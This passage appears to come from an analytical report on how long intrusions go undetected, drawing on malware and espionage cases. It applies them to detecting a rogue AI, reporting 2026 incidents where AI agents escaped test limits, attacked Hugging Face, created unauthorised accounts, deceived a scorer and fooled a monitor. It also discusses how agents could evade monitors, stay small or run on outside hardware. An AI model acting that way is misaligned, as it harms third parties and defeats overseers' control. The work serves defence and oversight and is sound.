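Nine rows are too few to show what is normal, and most of the cases are in the table because they were unusual. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* covers a much larger sample, the intrusions the company investigated in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. In 2015 it was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel, a security news site.

The median known case lasted 122 days, both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

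By this measure, the intruders who spent several months in FireEye's network were not unusual for spies. The 23 months for the SolarWinds compromise as a whole looks much more extreme, partly because it is a discovery lag and not a dwell time.

Mandiant also records how victims found out. The 2024 figure for attackers in the table below is what remains after the other two.

| How the victim first learned of the intrusion | All cases, 2024 | All cases, 2025 | Ransomware cases, 2025 |
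|---|---|---|---|
| Found evidence itself | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| Heard from an outside organisation | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| Heard from the attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

The median dwell time was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 days when an outsider told them. This doesn't prove that better internal monitoring would have shortened dwell time by 16 days, because the two groups probably contain different kinds of attack. Noisy intrusions are easier for victims to find early, which leaves a larger share of quiet ones for outsiders to report.

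Ransomware lowers the overall median dwell time because the attackers have to announce themselves. They encrypt the victim's files, or threaten to publish them, and then demand money. Dwell time in these cases often reflects how long the attackers chose to wait more than how well the victim could detect them.

Adding short ransomware attacks to a sample can greatly reduce the median duration. For example, six hypothetical intrusions that last 10, 15, 20, 40, 120 and 400 days have a median of 30 days. Adding three ransomware attacks that last three, five and six days lowers the median to 15, even though nobody caught the first six intruders any sooner.

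By Mandiant's figures, ransomware made up at most about a third of cases. Attackers informed 14% of all victims and 44% of ransomware victims, so if all of those messages came from ransomware attacks, ransomware accounted for about 32% of cases (0.14 ÷ 0.44). Outsiders would then have reported about 43% of the remaining intrusions, which is less encouraging than the 34% for the whole sample.

Attackers can also shorten dwell times by working faster. In 30% of ransomware cases, the attackers used an earlier compromise, often by another group that passed on its access. The median time for such a hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This gives defenders less time to act on a minor alert, and a shorter attack will look like quicker detection in the statistics.

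The same caution applies to the rise from 11 to 14 days. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, says in the summary *M-Trends 2026* that the rise probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. The full report puts more weight on the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share the year before, while the share of groups seeking money fell from 55% to 41%. This change in the mix could have raised the median even if no group had become harder to detect.

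It is therefore difficult to tell from the medians alone how much of the fall since 2015 came from better defence and how much from ransomware becoming much more common. Internal detection has improved recently, and a decade of new monitoring tools probably helped.

### Zero-day attacks in Symantec's records

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, measured how long attackers could use an undisclosed software flaw anywhere. This is closer than dwell time to the discovery lag in the cases above. They searched 32 billion reports in Symantec's download records and identified the malicious files using separate records of 225 million detections of known malware.

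The 18 flaws in the study had been under attack for a median of eight months before disclosure. The dates listed in the study give an average of about 360 days, rather than the stated 312. Attackers used fifteen of the flaws against no more than 102 machines each, out of the 11 million in the records. An antivirus company is unlikely to receive a sample of something that rare unless a victim notices it.

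The longest attack used the Windows shortcut flaw that later helped expose Stuxnet. The attack first appears in the download records on 13 February 2008, nine months before the Zlob variant that Symantec had identified as an early use of the flaw. The records began that month, so the attack may have started earlier.

Bilge and Dumitras may also have overestimated how long some attacks lasted. They dated each attack from the earliest file that Symantec's signatures assigned to a malware family, but early members of a family may not have used the flaw that later members did. This error is especially likely for attacks linked to several large families, such as those that used the shortcut flaw.

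Disclosure of a flaw doesn't always mean that an attack has been recognized, because a software maker may find and fix a flaw without knowing that anyone has used it. Before the study, nobody had connected 11 of the flaws with zero-day attacks, so those attacks probably went unrecognized until then, in some cases for more than three years after disclosure.

After each flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks on it rose by a factor of between two and 100,000, because other criminals began to use it. Most of the attacks that defenders see on such a flaw therefore come after its disclosure.

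### BRICKSTORM

Espionage intrusions of that length still happen. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign by suspected Chinese spies against American law firms, software providers and other technology businesses. The intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. That figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise a lot, so it is not directly comparable with Mandiant's medians.

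The intruders put their backdoor on appliances, which are special-purpose machines such as firewalls and the servers that manage virtual computers. Companies often don't inventory or monitor these machines. In at least two cases, the intruders used such a server to copy a company's most sensitive Windows machines. They never switched the copies on, so the security software inside wasn't running when they read the stored passwords.

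Signatures from one victim were of limited use to the next because Yoder and colleagues never saw the intruders reuse a server name or an identical copy of the backdoor. After one victim had begun investigating, the intruders installed a copy with a timer that kept it silent until a date months ahead.

Several Mandiant customers found the BRICKSTORM backdoor by searching their backups for patterns in its code. Mandiant published patterns of this kind, which match code more loosely than a fingerprint does. In several cases the intruders had already deleted the backdoor from the live machine, and the only evidence of it was in the backup.

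In another case, unusual connections from a file-storage appliance led the security company Volexity to intruders who had been inside parts of the network for at least 18 months, according to VPN Central's *Chinese APT VerdantBamboo used BRICKSTORM malware to hide on firewalls*. The Hacker News (2026) dates the discovery to September 2025, the month Yoder and colleagues published their warning.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

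The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 resembled SolarWinds in method but lasted about a month. XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless contribution on 29 October 2021 from someone using the name Jia Tan. Over the next year, others, probably using fake identities, complained that Collin was slow and urged him to hand over the project. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the software directly.

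On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in files that looked like test data, and released it in a new version the next day. The script that activated it was in the release package but not in the public source code, so a reviewer who read only the source would have missed it. On some Linux systems, the altered code ran inside the program that handles remote logins, where it was meant to let the attacker run commands without logging in.

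Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the xz backdoor while running routine speed tests, according to TechSpot's *Linux could have been brought down by backdoor* (2024). In his own report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund describes noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time. A login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds took 0.8, because the backdoor searched through the program's memory each time it started. Freund wrote that he was "*not* a security researcher", and at first he thought that someone had tampered only with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux.

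The backdoor caused errors as well as the delay. From 4 March, a tool that checks how programs use memory reported them on Red Hat's versions of Linux. Jia Tan published a false explanation on 8 March and altered the backdoor the next day to stop the errors. Freund had seen such errors too, and they were among the oddities he was trying to explain.

Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March, 34 days after Jia Tan added it. The lag is 881 days if counted from Jia Tan's first contribution, but the early contributions seem to have been harmless preparation. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that Freund apparently caught the backdoor before anyone could use it. It had mainly reached test versions of Linux, which few organisations use for important work.

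### The attacks missing from every sample

All these figures come from attacks that somebody discovered. The longest-running attacks are the most likely to be missing, because many are still running or ended without anyone noticing.

Suppose that 1,000 intrusions begin at an even pace between January 2021 and December 2025, and that defenders find half of them after one month and the other half after ten years. A researcher who gathers every known case at the end of 2025 will have about 490, all with a lag of one month, since a few of the most recent intrusions are still undiscovered. The true average lag is 60.5 months, but the researcher can't tell this from the sample, because defenders won't start finding the other 500 until 2031.

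Mandiant's method differs slightly because it counts the cases it investigates in a given year, regardless of when they began. If the pattern in the example had continued unchanged for decades, half of each year's discoveries would be ten-year cases, and the sample would be accurate. But if the number of new intrusions doubled every ten years, each year's discoveries would contain two quick cases for every ten-year case, so ten-year cases would make up a third of the sample instead of half. In both situations, the sample would miss intrusions that nobody ever finds.

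Bilge and Dumitras's study has the opposite limitation, because its records start too late. By its dates, the ten flaws disclosed in 2008 and 2009 had been under attack for an average of 213 days before disclosure, and the eight disclosed in 2010 and 2011 for an average of 544 days. Eighteen flaws is a small sample, but the simplest explanation for the difference is that the records covered more of the time before the later disclosures.

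Mandiant's figures probably also leave out many very short intrusions, because a company that blocks an intruder within minutes has little reason to hire Mandiant. The median for all intrusions could therefore be shorter than 14 days, even if there are many more very long ones than anyone knows.

A deliberate search reduces the bias because it can find an attack that raised no alarm. The Stack reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expected many organisations that searched for BRICKSTORM to find that the intruders had been there for some time. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* says Google expected traces to keep turning up for at least two years. If so, the average of 393 days was an early estimate and may rise as victims find older intrusions.

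AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Anthropic's second search is the most complete check of this kind among the cases here, because it covered transcripts whether or not anyone had suspected them.

### How much was luck

Famous cases exaggerate how often defenders find stealthy attacks by accident. Many of these discoveries seem to have depended on chance. Ulasen had a friend in Iran, FireEye's staff asked about a phone, and Freund happened to be measuring speeds.

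One reason is that routine discoveries rarely become famous. In Mandiant's sample, 52% of victims found the evidence themselves, but journalists and historians are less interested in a security team that reads an alert and removes an intruder than in an engineer who noticed a half-second delay.

Another is that the first discovery hides later ones that might have happened without it. Suppose 500 people each have an independent 1% chance of noticing a backdoor within a year. The chance that at least one of them notices is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Whoever does will still look very lucky, because that person had only a 1% chance.

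XZ Utils fits this description fairly well. The backdoor slowed logins on every machine where it was active, and its memory errors had already appeared on other people's systems. A change that Linux developers had accepted on 5 March would also have cut the connection the backdoor relied on, once the change reached users. Someone else might well have found the backdoor if Freund had not. The timing was more a matter of luck, since the backdoor could have reached a great many ordinary servers within a few more months.

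The missed signals suggest that luck played some part in detection. Behrooz correctly suspected a virus in 2009, and nobody followed it up. Other people must have noticed a delay or a strange connection, found a plausible explanation and gone back to work, but we learn of them only if someone later discovers the attack.

Luck probably mattered most for fast16. Few people were in a position to make the discovery, so it is much harder to argue that someone else would soon have made it.

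## What the record suggests for detecting a rogue AI

No AI model in the 2026 incidents is reported to have left the hardware its developer or tester was running it on. The agents attacked other people's computers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI could stop them and had records of what they did. An AI that copied itself to outside hardware would be much more like malware, because its developer could no longer switch it off or read its logs.

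### Which triggers a rogue AI would set off

| Trigger | AI on its developer's machines | AI on outside hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Computing load and bills | Easily lost among large training runs and tests | Conspicuous if a large model uses chips that someone else pays for |
| New accounts and credentials | Likely if it tries to widen its access | Likely, since it needs machines, storage or money |
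| Unusual traffic | Clear if the machine should be sealed off, unclear if it may use the internet | Clear while the model is moving, less so later |
| Search of stored model logs | Possible, often including written reasoning | Only for the period before it left |
| A victim's complaint | Possible, if the victim can find the developer | Possible, but the trail may end at another victim's server |

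The largest models are hard to run unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Running it takes a group of specialised chips, and whoever pays for them would probably notice a bill for work that nobody had ordered. Smaller models need much less hardware. An agent also puts little load on its victim's computers if the model runs elsewhere. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was paying for the computing. None of the alerts OpenAI has described came from how much computing the agents used, although their traffic broke the package store.

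New accounts are a more promising sign, because an agent often needs something that another organisation controls. According to OpenAI, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a review of the incidents by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how Claude Mythos 5 set about publishing its malicious package. It needed an account with the software repository, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then registered another way. Each request gave an outside company a chance to notice something. Leaked passwords reduce these chances, because an agent using one looks like the account's owner.

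Whether traffic looks unusual depends on what the machine is supposed to do. AISI already had finer controls on network access in all its other tests, so an unexpected connection would have been easier to spot in those. The model's size is again a disadvantage for an AI trying to leave. A terabyte takes more than two hours to send at a gigabit per second, and few people have a good reason to copy a whole model out of a developer's network.

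Anthropic found all four of its incidents by searching stored logs, a method that would largely miss an AI running on outside hardware. The developer would still have the records from before the AI left, and these might show how it got out. Investigators could read its later reasoning only if the new hardware stored it and they could obtain the machine.

A victim can report an attack no matter where the AI is running, but has to notice it first. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that used AI to defend itself. Some victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing. Even if a victim traced an attack to a rented or hijacked server, the server's owner might know nothing about it, in which case no one would have recognised that a rogue AI was responsible.

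### How far the malware analogy holds

The comparison with malware is useful mainly because the evidence is similar. A rogue AI that enters someone's computer has to log in, run commands and move data, and each of these can leave a trace. The people who saw the traces in 2026 also made some of the same kinds of mistakes people had made with malware. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a port sweep, much as the researchers at the MIT Media Lab blamed a local fault for their slow machines.

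Malware is a fixed program until its makers change it, so a copy from one victim can help protect the next. An archive may also keep a copy for years, which is how fast16 was found. A rogue AI agent can write new commands at every step and may leave no program behind. That makes it more like the people behind BRICKSTORM, who apparently never reused a server name, than like a worm. So Mandiant's median dwell times for intrusions run by people, 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, are probably a better starting point than the lags of the Morris worm or Stuxnet. They are only a starting point, because spies have had years of practice at staying hidden and each dwell time covers only one victim.

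AI developers also differ from Stuxnet's makers, who knew what they had released and kept quiet about it. A developer normally wants to know if its system is misbehaving, and it has the best records. But it may be less eager to tell others, as OpenAI was with the German wiki.

### Arguments for shorter and longer lags

The best reason to expect shorter lags is that current models write out much of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Models would undermine this method if they could easily adjust their reasoning for an observer, but OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that they have difficulty doing so and presents this as reassuring. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote very openly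 in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated scorer.

Somebody still has to read and understand the text. The record of Anthropic's January incident sat in storage for months. According to MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), a digest of research on AI agents, the AI analysts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research used to read OpenAI's transcripts repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Some major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. Researchers also worry that future models' reasoning may be less informative.

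An imperfect monitor can still catch a lot. If it misses nine out of ten suspicious steps, and the misses are independent, it has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 such steps (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). In practice, though, the misses may share a cause. Anthropic's new monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated, so more steps of the same kind would not have made detection more likely.

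Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did to find the break-in and reconstruct it. The attacking agents were just as fast, though, taking about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or nearly 4,000 a day, so even a one-day lag left time for a lot of damage. But their speed also helped Hugging Face's investigators realise that they were dealing with AI. High speed may therefore shorten the lag in days while increasing the harm done each day.

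The first rogue AIs are also likely to be clumsy, which would give people a chance to improve their defences. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled before the July attack, judges that agents were nowhere near able to keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down. Several of the agents in 2026 were clumsy. They overloaded a server, set off security alerts and argued with a student in public.

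Later agents may be more careful. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that stopping the Hugging Face incident does not guarantee control over agents that are harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it leaves open whether today's safeguards will work against agents that can understand and plan around them. An agent can also change its behaviour once somebody becomes suspicious, as the one in AISI's test did after Sinan Can Demir challenged it, and no worm in the older cases could have done that. Demir persisted, but adapting after the first alarm could help an agent a great deal if the person who raised the alarm gives up or has nobody to tell.

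A rogue AI might also choose to stay small, as the SolarWinds attackers did, though running fewer copies would give it less computing power and slow its progress. The agents in the 2026 tests showed little sign of such patience, but they were trying to finish a task within hours or days. A system with a longer-term goal would have more reason to wait.

Legitimate agents will probably make detection harder as they become more common. If a company's own agents log in at night and contact hundreds of services, an intruder doing the same won't stand out. In *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues warn of a coming gap in the ability to detect attacks by AI agents. Companies could keep a register of their agents, with a person responsible for each, and treat any unregistered agent as an intruder. A register would not have helped at OpenAI, where staff knew which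 test the agents belonged to and let it continue.

The case for expecting shorter detection lags is stronger when a rogue AI runs on its developer's own machines, provided that somebody acts on the alerts. On outside hardware, defenders usually can't read the AI's written reasoning, and their main advantage is that the AI needs computing power. A lag of weeks or months, as with human spies, seems quite possible there.

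### Why a lag matters more when a program copies itself

If the number of copies doubles at a steady rate, the number at recognition is

N = N0 × 2^(T/d)

where N0 is the number of copies at the start, T is the discovery lag and d is the doubling time. OpenAI's lag for the July attack was 12 days. A single copy that doubled every four days would double three times in that period, which makes eight copies (2³). The table compares this with AISI's lag of three days and with the 55 days from the first forbidden internet access at OpenAI.

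| Doubling time | Copies after 3 days | Copies after 12 days | Copies after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 | 4,096 | 36 million billion |
| 4 days | 1.7 | 8 | about 13,800 |
| 30 days | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The doubling times are invented, since none of these agents is known to have copied itself to other hardware. The fractions are averages. If the number of copies doubled every day, finding the AI a day sooner would halve it, but if it doubled every 30 days, even finding the AI a week sooner would make little difference.

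The Slammer worm shows that even a short delay in understanding malware can be too long if it spreads very fast. Slammer began to spread at about 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. The worm fitted into one network packet of 404 bytes. David Moore and colleagues later reconstructed the outbreak and estimated that the number of infected machines initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

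Slammer was easy to notice. It clogged networks so badly that it disrupted cash machines and airline flights, and administrators could stop its traffic by blocking a single port. But by the time people had worked this out and passed it on, the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. Understanding the worm within an hour, which would have been an excellent result against Stuxnet, was too slow to prevent Slammer's spread.

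The same outbreak shows the formula's most obvious weakness, which is that it ignores limits on growth. Ten minutes is about 70 doublings at Slammer's initial rate, which would give more than a billion trillion copies. The worm slowed down within minutes because it had used up the available network capacity, and then it ran out of vulnerable machines. A rogue AI would reach its limits at a different point. A terabyte-sized model is about 2.5 billion times as large as Slammer and needs scarce hardware, so it could not double every few seconds. The table's figure of 36 million billion copies is also impossible, because far fewer computers exist.

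The formula also treats the lag as fixed, although more copies give people more chances to notice one. Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of being noticed each day, independently of the others. A single copy that never spreads has an even chance of lasting about 693 days. If the copies double every 30 days, the chance of discovery reaches 50% after about 123 days, when 17 copies are running. If they double every day, it reaches 50% after about nine days, when about 480 copies are running. Faster growth therefore shortens the lag but leaves more copies to clean up. These figures depend heavily on the copies being noticed independently. If they all look harmless to the same detection tool, additional copies raise the chance of discovery much less.

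Recognizing a rogue AI doesn't stop it from spreading, either. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and reported that the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July. Staff then found another version of the model, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't report that this version was doing any harm, and all of this happened on computers the company controlled. If an AI doubling every four days kept spreading for the nine days from 20 to 29 July, the eight copies in the table would become 38.

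The formula leaves out copies that fail or that someone deletes by chance, and it assumes that all copies matter equally. For an AI that needs a particular password or a large group of chips, one well-placed copy could be more dangerous than a hundred others.

### Proposals for earlier warning

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It listed seven indicators that an AI may be escaping control:

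- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- acting to preserve itself
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing an unintended goal that had happened to work in training
- drifting away from its intended behaviour over time

Evidence of these behaviours then determines a warning level.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators |
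| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have broken down, corrections do not work and harm is on a large scale |

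On 6 August, IST placed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2. One could argue for a higher level, because IST's own analysis found that the agent in AISI's most serious case acquired resources without permission, deceived people and manipulated them. The description of Level 4 includes three such indicators in one case, but it also includes widespread incidents, and incidents were not yet widespread. The right level depends on whether a case must meet the whole description or only part of it.

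The levels would not have shortened any of the lags, because they classify incidents that people already know about. The indicators might have been more useful. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found a clear example of acquiring resources without permission. If company rules had required staff to report any such indicator to senior managers, OpenAI might have stopped the test before the attack on Hugging Face. A checklist alone would probably not have been enough, since the responders already had the facts and still let the test continue.

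A year earlier, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for RAND. They found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A firm threshold would have helped more than any other measure they discuss. If one had been in force on 27 June, it could have ended the test 11 days before the agents got back onto the internet.

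Somani and colleagues also found that detection relied on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by outsiders. In 2026, agents got out of hand during such tests. Among other measures, the paper suggests that governments consider mandatory incident reporting. If such a rule had covered suspected break-ins at software customers in 2020, it might have brought together the three separate suspicions about SolarWinds' product. In 2026, a reporting rule might have brought the wiki incident to light before September.

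RAND's recommendation to track computing resources would not have shortened the lag in any of these cases, because the agents ran on computers that people had deliberately given them. It could help much more with an AI on outside hardware, where unexplained use of many specialised chips might be the first sign. Freely available models make this harder, because anyone can run or modify one without the developer's knowledge.

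The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has instead looked for signs of scheming in public posts. Its study *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) used posts on X that contained screenshots of conversations with AI systems or links to them. From 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, it identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, after removing duplicates and any incident that scored below five out of nine on its scale of evidence. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold.

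The count has continued to rise. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports more than 300 incidents in July, nearly double the number in June. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 in the year so far. Most reports came from software developers, and each incident was counted only because a user noticed it, thought it mattered and posted about it. The rise could reflect more capable models, wider use or more willingness to report, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not claim to know which. They also warn that some transcripts may be fake, and that poor ability may explain the most harmful incidents better than scheming does.

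Some of these cases also took time to uncover. One agent reportedly passed itself off as a different model for seven hours. The chatbot Grok is said to have invented review queues and ticket numbers for months while a user submitted edits to an online encyclopedia. The user could read the whole conversation but had no way to check whether the queues existed.

The method's main attraction is speed, because public posts can reveal an incident within minutes, but only if someone has recognised it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that existing databases can take weeks or months to add an incident, and that the European Union's AI Act allows two to 15 days to report a serious one. An AI that doubled every day would multiply more than 32,000-fold in 15 days.

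A search of public transcripts would not have found the attacks by agents at OpenAI, AISI or Anthropic, because they happened in private tests, where no ordinary user could post a screenshot. A broader search of the open web might have shortened the wiki incident's 103-day lag, since the agents' messages were public from the start. It might also have helped with Stuxnet, if someone had been collecting posts like the one Behrooz wrote on the Siemens forum in 2009.

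### The monitoring adopted since July

IST found that none of the incidents it reviewed had real-time monitoring, which OpenAI and AISI have since concentrated on. Before July, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly when its own staff used models for coding. It has now extended the monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

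If OpenAI is right that the new monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach, the alert would have come by the early hours of 10 July. If staff had understood it, the lag would have fallen from 12 days to just over two at most. Monitoring training runs could have helped even more, because agents first used the package store to reach the internet during a training run on 26 May. An effective alert that day could have let staff close the route six weeks before the July attack.

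A monitor may raise too many alerts for staff to check carefully. In Anthropic's first search, six of the 141,006 runs were part of an incident. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would raise about 1,410 false alarms, and staff would need 705 hours to spend half an hour on each. Staff who have just dismissed hundreds of harmless alerts may well dismiss a real one. OpenAI has a rule that staff should pause a severe case unless they can show it is a false alarm. This makes a real alert harder to dismiss, but it also interrupts legitimate work. The company is also adding tripwires, which are decoys that harmless programs have little reason to touch, so they should produce fewer false alarms.

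AISI will no longer give agents internet access by default, and it is introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. In July, such monitoring could have cut AISI's detection lag from three days to hours or less, perhaps catching the agent before it submitted any malicious code. AISI is also checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. This would remove one of the conditions that seem to encourage agents to break the rules, though it would not speed up detection.

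These measures cover computers that OpenAI and AISI control. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, even though the labs moved quickly to lock their systems down after the summer. If an AI were already running on outside hardware, the first warning would probably have to come from a hosting company, a victim or someone who happened to look.
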